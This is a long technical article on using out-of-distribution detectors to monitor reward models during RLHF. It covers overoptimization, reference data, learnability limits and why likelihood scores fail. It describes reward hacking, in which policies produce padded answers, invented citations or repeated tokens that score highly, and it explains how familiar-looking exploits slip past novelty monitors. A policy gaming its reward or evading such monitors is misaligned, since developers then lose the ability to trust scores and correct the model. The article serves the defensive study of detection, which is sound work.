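# Known failures of deep out-of-distribution detection and their lessons for reward proxies

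## The job of a novelty detector beside a reward model

In machine learning, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognizing inputs unlike the data a model was trained on. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs will still assign one of those two labels to a photograph of a truck, sometimes with high confidence. An OOD detector is meant to flag such inputs. Several research communities have worked on this problem under different names, including anomaly detection and novelty detection (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2021).

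The same problem arises in training language models. Developers use a second network, the reward model, as a substitute for human judgment. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score predicting how good people would find the response. The language model being trained, called the policy, learns to write responses that score highly. As its responses change, the reward model eventually scores text unlike any on which people have checked it. A novelty detector beside the reward model is meant to detect when this happens.

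### How a reward model learns, and how a policy learns from it

Reward models learn from comparisons because people compare outputs more consistently than they score them. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave this as their main reason for asking people which of two short clips they preferred. With language models, people compare responses instead of clips. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset in which the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the human rater prefers the second answer.

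The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into a predicted preference. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, that the rater prefers the Ramaphosa answer. The training loss for this pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the rater's choice. The rater chose the Ramaphosa answer, so the loss is 0.31. It would have been 1.31 had the rater chosen the Zuma answer. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all the pairs. If it widens this gap from 1 to 2, the predicted probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Christiano and colleagues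 compare this method to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win.

Only the difference between two rewards matters in this formula. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would fit the rater's choice equally well, so a single reward has no meaning on its own and does not show whether a response is strange. To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. The new layer computes the reward from an embedding, the vector of internal features that represents the prompt and response (4,096 numbers in the language model LLaMA 7B, according to Liu and colleagues). Information missing from the embedding cannot affect the reward.

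Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to use. The policy usually starts as the SFT model, a language model after supervised fine-tuning on example responses. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. To keep the policy from running off, developers subtract a penalty, so that the quantity the policy maximizes is

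r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the policy and the SFT model give to response y after prompt x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A response that has become 20 times as probable as it was under the SFT model pays 3.0 times β. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, the standard measure of how far the policy has moved. It measures distance only, and the same divergence can go with better writing or with worse.

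### Where a score counts as evidence

Developers check a reward model by comparing its preferences with those of people on pairs it did not train on. Good agreement there is evidence about outputs of that kind, which make up the validated region. Policy training moves the outputs elsewhere. In the account of Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, optimization pulls the policy's distribution away from the SFT model's, and the reward model, which learned from the SFT model's responses, ends up scoring data it has not seen. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the name for the whole procedure.)

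*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a reason why a larger preference dataset may not fix this. A reward model that cannot represent human judgment exactly can only approximate it, and the best approximation depends on which outputs the model must fit. The best fit to the first policy's outputs is therefore generally not the best fit to a later policy's, even with unlimited data from the first policy.

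Training selects for high scores, so it favors responses that the reward model overestimates. The errors therefore matter more than they would if the policy met them at random. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes strong optimization as pushing the policy into regions thinly covered by the evaluator's training data, where superficial marks of quality dominate the score. A response that scores high there but that people would judge bad is a reward exploit.

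Overoptimization is training past the point where a higher score still means a better output. Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy gets better at earning reward even on new prompts, but the reward stops tracking what people want. Lambert's examples are wordy, confident-sounding answers and the repetition of rare tokens that raise the score. Researchers have measured how true quality rises and then falls as KL divergence grows.

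### The argument from continual correction

Lambert calls overoptimization unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is a learned model. But a reward model that can be wrong about outputs far from those it was validated on need not lead to disaster if people keep updating it. If they notice when the policy starts producing new kinds of output, judge a sample of them, and retrain the reward model on those judgments, the validated region moves with the policy. The reward model then has to be right only about the outputs the policy is producing now or will produce shortly.

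This goes back to an experiment in which Christiano and colleagues left out the correction. Their system trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots, and it normally collected comparisons throughout training. In one variant, they collected all the comparisons at the start. The results were poor. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same volley went on indefinitely. The comparisons came from the game's real score, so careless raters cannot explain the failure. Christiano and colleagues attributed it to the change in what the agent encountered as it learned, since the early comparisons had captured only part of the true reward. They concluded that human feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

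Developers of language models now run the same loop in rounds. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes each round as drawing two answers from the current policy, asking for a preference, adding it to everything collected so far, refitting the reward model, and training the policy again. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) write in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that the purpose is to give the policy a "robust, adaptive target".

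Wolf and colleagues tested how well this works over four rounds. They used a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. After a single round, the policy's score from the 7-billion-parameter model fell below zero once KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence. The best variant trained each new reward model on all the preferences collected so far and restarted the policy from the SFT model each time. Improvement slowed after the third round, and some overoptimization remained in every variant.

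The timing of the correction mattered too. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead of restarting, a policy that had overoptimized in the first two rounds did not recover in later ones, even though its reward model kept receiving fresh data. This is fair evidence that new judgments help, but less so when they come late. The experiment doesn't show how to tell when new judgments are needed, because it retrained on a fixed schedule, with 6,000 steps of policy training in each round.

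Fresh judgments can also fail to correct the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the policy's outputs become the next reward model's training data, while the usual algorithms treat the reward model as fixed. In their analysis, a policy that exploits a blind spot can produce data that reinforces it when the reward model is retrained. Their small-scale tests found this particularly likely when the reward model was too limited to represent the true objective. The argument for fresh judgments therefore depends on a reward model with enough capacity to learn the correction and on judges who can evaluate the outputs. Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 experiments, is optimistic about correcting models step by step, but notes in the essay *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that people can still read and understand what today's models produce, and that many current methods will not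 work the same way once they cannot.

### Who does the noticing

The argument's main premise is that somebody notices the departure in time. People cannot read every output. In the 2017 experiments, they gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, which made the method practical. An automatic procedure therefore has to choose which outputs people should review, or when to pause training until they have reviewed them. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* advises engineers to track the distribution of scores, disagreement among evaluators, and responses with unusually high reward but weak independent support.

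Christiano and colleagues already had such a procedure, but it was a weak point of their system. They trained several reward predictors, usually three, and sent people the pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

The novelty detector may share the reward model's errors, because it is usually a deep network trained on much the same data, and in some designs it reads the reward model's own embeddings. Suppose the reward model overrates a padded answer because its embedding for that answer is close to its embedding for a thorough one. A detector that uses the same embedding will then classify the padded answer as familiar. It will raise no flag, so nobody will collect new judgments, and the reward will keep climbing as it would in a healthy run. Continual correction protects against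 the reward model's errors only to the extent that the detector errs on different inputs, and whether it does is an empirical question.

### Scores, thresholds and measures

A novelty detector gives each output a novelty score and flags outputs that score above a threshold. It needs reference data, which are examples that count as familiar. The scores fall into three families. Likelihood scores are based on the probability a generative model assigns to an output, with lower probability meaning more novel. Feature-distance scores measure how far an output's embedding is from the embeddings of the reference data. Disagreement scores measure how much separately trained models disagree about an output.

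Unfamiliar outputs may be similar to the reference data (a near shift) or plainly different from it (a far shift). The invented example below uses ordinary, competent answers to everyday questions as its reference data and a threshold of 0.6. To keep the arithmetic simple, every unfamiliar output in the example is also bad, though this may not be true of real data.

| Output | Kind | Human judgment | Novelty score | Flagged |
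|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token repeated for a page | Far shift | Bad | 0.97 | Yes |
| Long string of punctuation | Far shift | Bad | 0.88 | Yes |
| Correct answer set out as a table | Familiar | Acceptable | 0.62 | Yes |
| Fluent answer with an invented citation | Near shift | Bad | 0.48 | No |
| Correct answer on an obscure subject | Familiar | Acceptable | 0.41 | No |
| Fluent answer padded with confident filler | Near shift | Bad | 0.35 | No |
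| Recipe | Familiar | Acceptable | 0.30 | No |
| Travel directions | Familiar | Acceptable | 0.22 | No |
| Definition of a word | Familiar | Acceptable | 0.15 | No |
| Short factual answer | Familiar | Acceptable | 0.10 | No |

Recall is the share of bad outputs that the detector flags, which here is two of four, or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs it flags, which here is one of six, or about 17%. Both depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.33, the detector would catch all four bad outputs but also flag two of the six acceptable ones.

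AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar output gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. For example, four unfamiliar and six familiar outputs make 24 pairs. If the unfamiliar output has the higher score in 21 of them, the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875.

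The detector misses both fluent exploits at the threshold of 0.6, even though its overall AUROC sounds respectable. Its AUROC is 1 on the far shifts and 0.75 on the near ones. Adding more gibberish to the test set would raise the overall AUROC without making the detector any better at finding padded answers or false citations.

AUROC also doesn't reflect how rare bad outputs are. Suppose a training run produces 100,000 responses, 1,000 of them bad, and the detector performs as it does in the table. At a threshold of 0.6, it flags 500 bad responses and 16,500 acceptable ones, so one in 34 flagged responses is bad. Lowering the threshold to 0.33 would catch all 1,000 bad responses, but someone would have to read 34,000 responses to find them.

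## Choosing what to flag and what to compare it with

In the example above, the detector gave a higher novelty score to a correct answer formatted as a table than to a fluent answer with an invented citation. Any threshold that flags the answer with the invented citation will therefore also flag the correct one. The detector ranked outputs by how unfamiliar they were, but its user wanted to find the bad ones.

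### Unfamiliar, misjudged and exploitative outputs

An output is unfamiliar if it is unlike the reference data. It is misjudged if the reward model ranks it differently than people would among responses to the same prompt. Misjudged outputs include all reward exploits, which are bad outputs with high scores, but also good answers with low scores. Both kinds can resemble the reference data.

The invented responses below answer the question of why water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains. The reference data are short prose explanations.

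| Response | Compared with the reference data | Reward model's ranking | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph explaining the lower air pressure | Familiar | About right | No |
| The same explanation as a dialogue between two hikers | Unfamiliar | About right | No |
| Correct derivation, mostly equations | Unfamiliar | Too low | No |
| Correct explanation in one short sentence | Familiar | Too low | No |
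| Confident paragraph blaming the lack of oxygen | Familiar | Too high | Yes |
| One rare token repeated for a page | Unfamiliar | Too high | Yes |

A perfect novelty detector would flag the dialogue, the equations and the repeated token, but only the repeated token is an exploit. The dialogue is harmless, though reviewing it takes some time. The paragraph about oxygen is wrong, but the detector passes it because it has the length and tone of a good answer. The two underrated answers are a different problem, because training makes the policy stop producing them and they soon disappear from the outputs that any monitor checks.

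Exploits that look familiar seem to be more common. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reviews earlier findings and concludes that reward hacking works mainly in ordinary language, through superficial features that go with high scores, such as length. But unfamiliar exploits also exist. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to search for responses that were unfamiliar and poor but still scored highly. The policy found them even against large reward models such as Nemotron 340B, and adding them to the training data made the reward models more robust. By design, the search left out familiar-looking exploits like the oxygen paragraph.

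Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how well unfamiliarity predicts error in image classifiers. They used the known labels to simulate a perfect novelty detector, which flagged every unfamiliar image and no familiar one, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. When the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object the classifier had never learned, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the errors (median recall was below 0.93). Recall was lower still for altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated) and for adversarial attacks. The exact figures, though not the direction of the result, depend on how many familiar images each test included. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) accepts the conclusion that novelty is at best a rough proxy for error, and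 *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a similar criticism in its title.

A reward model judging a new kind of response is more like a classifier given altered images than one given new kinds of object, because it can still rank the response correctly. A classifier of cats and dogs cannot be right about a truck, so flagging every truck never rejects a correct answer. But it can often classify an altered image correctly. At one level of brightening, the classifier that Guérin and colleagues tested still got 80% of images right, down from 94%. Developers should therefore expect even a perfect novelty detector to flag some responses that the reward model ranks correctly and to miss some errors on familiar responses.

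Another option is to train a detector on known errors. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tried this with a simulated robot. They covered part of its camera image and trained a simple classifier on the controlling network's activations to recognize the moments before a failure. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.972 in failed episodes with the same disturbance, but only 0.689 when they made the image jitter instead. Even the first figure is inflated, because the training and test episodes shared starting positions. A policy keeps finding new errors as it is optimized, so a detector of known errors needs to be paired with one that responds to novelty.

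### How a policy's outputs differ from a classifier's inputs

Researchers developed many novelty detectors to protect classifiers, whose inputs come from outside. Nobody picks the photograph of a truck because the classifier overrates it. Reinforcement learning does pick responses for their scores, and this makes a familiar appearance less reassuring. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the simplest form of the effect. If someone takes the best-scoring of K candidates, and the candidates share no common error, the score overstates that candidate's advantage by an average of

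(1 − h²) · σ · κ_K,

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects true quality, and κ_K is the number of standard deviations by which the best of K scores exceeds the mean on average. The formula concerns proposed changes to an AI system, but the arithmetic fits sampled responses too if their errors are random. Let σ be 1 and h² be 0.8, with normally distributed scores. The best of 10 responses then scores 1.54 above the mean, and 0.31 of that is error. For the best of 1,000, the error is 0.65.

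Policies can do more damage than this, because they can learn where the errors are systematic. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case, unrelated to language models, in which a model predicts past outcomes accurately, but the option it rates best lies where data are sparse and none of the predicted benefit is real. Selection does help a detector in one way, because a response with a low score is not an exploit and reviewers can concentrate on high scores.

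A response also comes with a prompt, and either can shift without the other. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, show how much such shifts can magnify a reward model's errors. They prove that

|average reward error on the policy's outputs| ≤ C · √L,

where L is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution. To get C, take the ratio of each output's probability under the policy to its probability in the training data, square it, average over the training data and take the square root. Suppose 1% of the training responses are tables, and the policy now writes tables half the time. The ratio is 50 for tables and about 0.5 for everything else, which makes C about 5. If √L is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error could then be as high as 0.25. This is a limit and not a forecast, and preference labels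 do not normally reveal L, so the bound is better for understanding the risk than for measuring it.

Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of one factor for the prompts and another for the responses. A detector that treats prompt and response as one text combines the two factors. It may flag an ordinary answer because the question is rare, or pass a polite refusal that is common in general but makes no sense after a request for a recipe. Separating the factors makes detection easier because developers choose the training prompts. They can give the same prompts to the SFT model and the policy, so any difference must lie in the responses.

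Detection is harder when inputs vary in length. An image classifier usually receives inputs of a fixed size, but a response may be a word or several pages, and the part that reveals an exploit may be only a few tokens long. Suppose an invented citation takes up 6 tokens of a 400-token answer, and each of those tokens scores 6 points higher for novelty than an ordinary token. The answer's average novelty rises by only 0.09, which normal variation between answers could easily hide. Scoring each passage separately avoids this dilution but creates more chances for a false positive. With 20 independent passages and a 1% false positive rate on each, the detector would flag at least one passage in 18% of acceptable answers.

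Detection is also harder because the policy producing the outputs changes throughout training. A test on this week's responses is weak evidence about next month's, and a threshold that suited the first checkpoint may not suit the tenth. It helps somewhat that developers know exactly when the policy changed and can compute how probable it makes any response.

The greatest advantage is that developers can test thousands of outputs from one policy together. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) point out in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that a detector guarding a classifier must judge one input at a time, whereas most statistical tests of whether data fit a distribution use many. Suppose 5% of the SFT model's answers contain tables, compared with 8% of the policy's. No single table would be unusual, but in 1,000 of the policy's answers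 the developer would expect about 50 tables, with a standard deviation of about 7, and would find about 80. The test shows that the policy has changed, but not whether the extra tables make the answers worse or which answers people should read.

### Choosing the reference data

The choice of reference data determines what an alarm means. Three sets are usually at hand.

| Reference data | Meaning of an alarm | What the detector misses |
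|---|---|---|
| The reward model's preference data | The reward model has not learned from outputs like this | Exploits resembling rejected or misranked responses |
| The SFT model's outputs | The policy has moved away from its starting point | Exploits that the SFT model already wrote now and then |
| Outputs of the last checkpoint that people judged | The policy has changed since the last review | Errors the reviewers overlooked, and exploits they caught but the reward model still overrates |

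Preference data correspond most closely to what the reward model has learned, but half of the responses in them were rejected. The outdated answer about South Africa's president appears in such a dataset as a rejected response, and a detector that ignores the preference labels will treat similar answers as familiar.

As a remedy, Guérin and colleagues suggest removing the examples that the guarded model gets wrong from the data used to fit the detector. They did this with a detector that draws boxes around the features of familiar images. Across all their tests, its average recall of errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision (the share of flagged images that were errors) stayed at about 0.68. The gain is small, but one of their classifiers had misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, so few were removed in that case. A reward model probably misranks a larger share of its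 training pairs, since raters disagree with one another, so the filter would remove more.

SFT outputs are the natural baseline for tests on many outputs because they are easy to generate for the same prompts the policy is answering. They are less useful for deciding whether to trust a score, because people may never have judged them. If the SFT model invents a citation in one answer out of 200 and the policy does so in one out of four, each invented citation still resembles some SFT outputs, so a detector that checks outputs one at a time can miss it. The detector also flags more and more outputs as the policy improves, even though training is meant to improve it.

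As a reference set, responses from the last judged checkpoint come closest to the validated region, but the sample is small. A type of response that makes up 1% of the policy's outputs has a 5% chance of being absent from 300 judged responses, and the detector may then flag it as new. Replacing the reference set after every review also lets the policy drift a long way through changes that are each too small to notice.

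The best reference set for deciding whether to trust a score therefore combines outputs from every round of review, keeping only those on which the reward model agreed with the judges. Outputs on which they disagreed are more useful as examples of what to flag. New judgments also help the reward model itself. Tang and colleagues note that preference data closer to the policy's outputs can lower C. If half of the new training responses were tables, C in the earlier example would fall from 5 to 1.

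### What familiar data alone cannot reveal

Better reference data cannot produce a detector that works for everything. Zhang and colleagues prove this even for a detector that knows the exact distribution of the familiar data. Suppose the SFT model gives 1,000 answers with equal probability, and a faulty policy gives the same one of them every time. A detector that scores answers by their probability under the SFT model will flag the faulty policy exactly as often as it flags the SFT model. Any score that gives different outputs the same value has this problem, because another distribution can produce the same scores from different outputs. The repetition would be visible in a batch of answers, but not in their scores alone.

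Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when a detector could succeed given enough reference data in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* The learner sees only familiar examples, then must sort a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. The familiar and unfamiliar examples come from two distributions, which may be any pair in a specified collection. Detection is learnable for that collection if a single algorithm, given enough data, gets as close as desired to the lowest error its type of detector allows. The same guarantee on how fast the gap shrinks must hold for every pair.

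If the collection contains all possible pairs, detection is not learnable, because the two distributions in a pair can overlap. Suppose 5% of the reference answers are padded and a bad policy writes only padded answers. Flagging padded answers reduces the total error if the bad policy supplies more than about 5% of the mixture, and increases it otherwise. The reference data contain no information about that proportion.

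Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even without overlap if the detectors have finite VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern of yes-and-no answers they can reproduce. Ordinary neural networks of a fixed size generally have finite VC dimension, which normally guarantees that learning is possible in standard classification. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, so the difficulty does not come from having to choose one.

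Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, removed the limit on the type of detector and let the learner take as many examples as each case required, but detection was still not always learnable. Any finite sample leaves gaps, and the unfamiliar outputs may lie in them. The learner must either risk accepting these or reject familiar outputs that also fall in the gaps. If 10% of the test data are unfamiliar, flagging nothing gives an error of 10%, and no method can guarantee an expected error below 9% in every case where familiar and unfamiliar outputs don't overlap.

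Detection becomes learnable when a further assumption rules out unfamiliar data in the gaps between reference examples. The simplest assumption is a known minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar examples. The learner can then accept everything within that distance of a reference example. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar example, and it covers more of the familiar region as the sample grows. If the size of that region also has a known limit, Garov and Chaudhuri can say in advance how many examples are enough. A known limit on how sharply the density of the data can change has a similar effect, provided familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap.

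Fang and colleagues' other conditions include having a finite number of possible inputs together with a sufficiently flexible class of detectors. Another, for a finite number of familiar distributions, is what they call compatibility. It requires that, for each familiar distribution, a single detector come close to the best possible result on that distribution and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it.

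### Whether a policy's outputs meet the conditions

Limiting the length of text helps little, even though it makes the number of possible inputs finite. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens still allows about 10^450 responses of 100 tokens. Fang and colleagues' theorem for finite input spaces requires a class containing almost every conceivable detector, and training with such a class reveals little about responses outside the training data.

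The condition of no overlap normally fails. A language model gives every token some probability, so the SFT model could write anything the policy writes, unless developers cut off improbable tokens during sampling. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the distributions overlap, no test on single outputs can be free of error. But Tang and colleagues' bound shows that if the reward model's errors are small on its training distribution, they can become large on average only if C is large. This means the policy must write some kinds of output far more often than they occur in the training data. A test on many outputs can detect this change in frequency if it measures the right feature, even if individual exploits look familiar.

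A minimum distance is more plausible between embeddings than between texts. Garov and Chaudhuri observe that a suitable network may separate familiar from unfamiliar data in its internal features. The embedding of a page of one repeated token could well be far from that of every ordinary answer. But the oxygen paragraph and the air-pressure paragraph differ in only a few words, and a network whose training never required telling them apart may give them nearly the same embedding. The method also requires developers to know the minimum distance in advance, and they can hardly estimate it without examples of what they want to detect.

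Compatibility is easier to achieve, because developers can shorten the list of things to detect. Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude from their theorem that a detection task has to specify which unfamiliar distributions matter. A developer might build separate detectors for repeated tokens, growing length and unsupported citations. These detectors can't be relied on to catch an exploit that nobody has thought of.

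The impossibility results also assume that the learner sees no unfamiliar data before the test. This is realistic for a classifier, but developers can sample a policy's outputs as often as they like before updating it on the reward model's scores. Fang and colleagues mention a separate branch of theory for learners that have unlabeled test data during training. A developer could train a classifier to tell the current policy's answers from the reference answers and look at what it uses to separate them. In the example about boiling water, the classifier might first learn that the policy had started writing dialogues, and a person would still have to decide whether that was a fault.

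## Scoring by likelihood: why unfamiliar data can look more probable

Once developers have reference data, the intuitive way to score an output's novelty is by its likelihood under a generative model trained on that data. They flag outputs with low likelihood. Christopher Bishop proposed this method in 1994 for checking the inputs of neural networks, reasoning that a network has probably learned from too few examples in a low-likelihood region to be reliable there.

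Experiments on images in 2018 showed that a generative model can assign higher density to data it was not trained on than to its training data. Generative models seem suited to detecting unfamiliar data because training raises the density at the reference examples, and a density must integrate to 1 over all possible inputs, so it should fall elsewhere.

### The 2018 experiments

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested three kinds of generative model. PixelCNN predicts an image one pixel at a time from the pixels before it. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns a short code for each image and a network that rebuilds the image from the code. Glow is a normalizing flow, which turns an image into an equally long list of noise values through reversible steps. Its log density for an image x is

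log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

where f is the map from images to noise and p_z is the density of a standard Gaussian. The last term, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x.

The main test used two sets of small color photographs, CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and SVHN (house numbers). Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues reported bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of an image's density, divided by 3,072, so a lower figure means a more probable image. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow averaged 3.464 on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 on SVHN. It therefore assigned the house numbers higher probability on average, by 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image.

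The same thing happened with other pairs. After training on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), Glow averaged 2.958 bits per dimension on new clothing images and 1.833 on the handwritten digits of MNIST. It also gave SVHN a higher likelihood than its own training data after training on CelebA (celebrity faces) or ImageNet (a large and varied collection of photographs). PixelCNN and the VAE showed the effect on both pairs the researchers tried. Stopping training early would not have helped, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models barely changed the gap. The most probable images were those with every pixel the same, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

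The effect occurs in only one direction. A Glow model trained on SVHN correctly gives CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) measured an AUROC of 0.063 for a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, so it ranked the two datasets almost exactly backwards. Reversing the score would raise this AUROC to 0.937 but lower that of a flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10 from 0.987 to 0.013.

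Unfamiliar data can look more probable even without a deep network. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10 using only the means and covariances of the pixel values. Its likelihood had an AUROC of 0.02 against SVHN, which means that SVHN images almost always received a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. If text behaved the same way, a policy whose answers had become simpler and more uniform could look more familiar than the reference answers.

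### High density with almost no probability

A density is probability per unit of volume, so a region can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability. The standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is an extreme case. Its log density is

log p(x) = −(d/2) · log(2π) − |x|²/2,

where d is 3,072 and |x| is the distance of x from the origin. At the origin the last term is zero. For a random sample, |x|² is a sum of 3,072 squared values that average 1 each, so it comes to about 3,072, with a standard deviation of 78. The origin therefore beats a typical sample by about 1,536 nats (units of natural logarithm), give or take 39.

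Samples still almost never land near the origin; they lie at a distance of about √3,072, or 55, from it. At half that distance the density is higher by a factor of e^1,152, but a ball of half the radius has only 1/2^3,072 of the volume, or about e^−2,129. The loss of volume far outweighs the gain in density, so the chance that a sample falls within half the usual distance is below e^−977, or about 1 in 10^424.

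Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, give a visual version. If the Gaussian's center is a plain gray image, gray has the highest density, but no sample ever looks like it. Samples come from what information theorists call the typical set, where the log density is close to its average. A batch of N outputs is in the typical set if

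| −(1/N) · Σ log p(x_n) − H | ≤ ε,

where H is the entropy, the average of −log p over the distribution's own samples, and ε is a small tolerance. For a single sample from a standard Gaussian, the condition reduces to ½ · |d − |x|²| ≤ ε, which describes a thin shell around the origin. The origin misses it by 1,536 nats.

A whole dataset can lie inside the shell. Suppose the model is again a standard Gaussian that describes the reference data perfectly, and each coordinate of the new data has the same mean but half the standard deviation. The average of x²/2 is 0.5 for a reference coordinate and 0.125 for a new one. The new data's average log-likelihood is therefore higher by 0.375 nats per dimension, or 1,152 nats over 3,072 dimensions. Nalisnick and colleagues measured a gap about twice as large, roughly 2,290 nats, between SVHN and CIFAR-10.

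### What makes simple images dense

Nalisnick and colleagues' 2018 explanation resembles this calculation. They approximated the log density by a quadratic around the average image. If the two datasets have the same average, the advantage of the new data is roughly

½ · Tr[ ∇² log p · (Σ_new − Σ_ref) ],

where ∇² log p is the matrix of second derivatives at the average image, the Σs are covariance matrices, and Tr adds up the diagonal. (For the Gaussian above, each dimension contributes ½ · (−1) · (0.25 − 1), which is again 0.375.) SVHN and CIFAR-10 do have similar averages, and SVHN's variance is between 11% and 21% lower, depending on the color channel. For a restricted version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, the researchers showed that the formula favors SVHN whatever weights the model learns. They also raised the likelihood of both datasets by moving all the pixels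 closer to gray.

Variance cannot fully explain this, however. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) added faint random noise to the SVHN images. The pixel variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. The formula predicts almost no change in likelihood, yet SVHN's likelihood under Glow dropped below CIFAR-10's. The experiment used the usual version of Glow, whose volume term varies between images. It therefore shows that the result for the restricted version does not extend to the usual one, but it does not contradict that result.

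Such faint noise can matter because it makes each pixel harder to predict from its neighbors. The increase in variance implies noise with a standard deviation of about 1.6 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Suppose a model can predict the pixels of a smooth image with an error of 1 level. The noise would raise the error to √(1² + 1.6²), or about 1.9 levels, and add about 0.9 bits per dimension (log₂ 1.9). That would remove most of SVHN's advantage of 1.1 bits.

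Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, express this in terms of entropy. For any new data,

average log p = −KL(new data ‖ model) − entropy of the new data.

A detector needs the KL divergence, which measures how badly the model describes the new data. But the likelihood also depends on the new data's randomness, or entropy, which is low when the data are predictable. In the example with half the standard deviation, the new data have 0.693 nats less entropy per dimension than the reference data and a divergence of 0.318, which leaves the likelihood advantage of 0.375. Lu and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation well, because noise adds a lot of entropy to a smooth image while hardly changing its variance.

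Entropy is a property of a distribution. Its counterpart for a single image is complexity, which researchers often approximate by compressed file size. Serrà and colleagues (2020) found that likelihood falls as compressed size rises. This also holds among familiar images. When Lu and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 test images from most to least likely under PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, the ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with a ranking from smallest to largest JPEG file.

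Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) looked for the cause in the flows themselves. According to Kamkari and colleagues' summary of their work, the flows' convolutional layers focus on fine local detail and correlations between neighboring pixels. Images of house numbers share these features with photographs of animals, so the flows can assign them a high likelihood despite their very different content.

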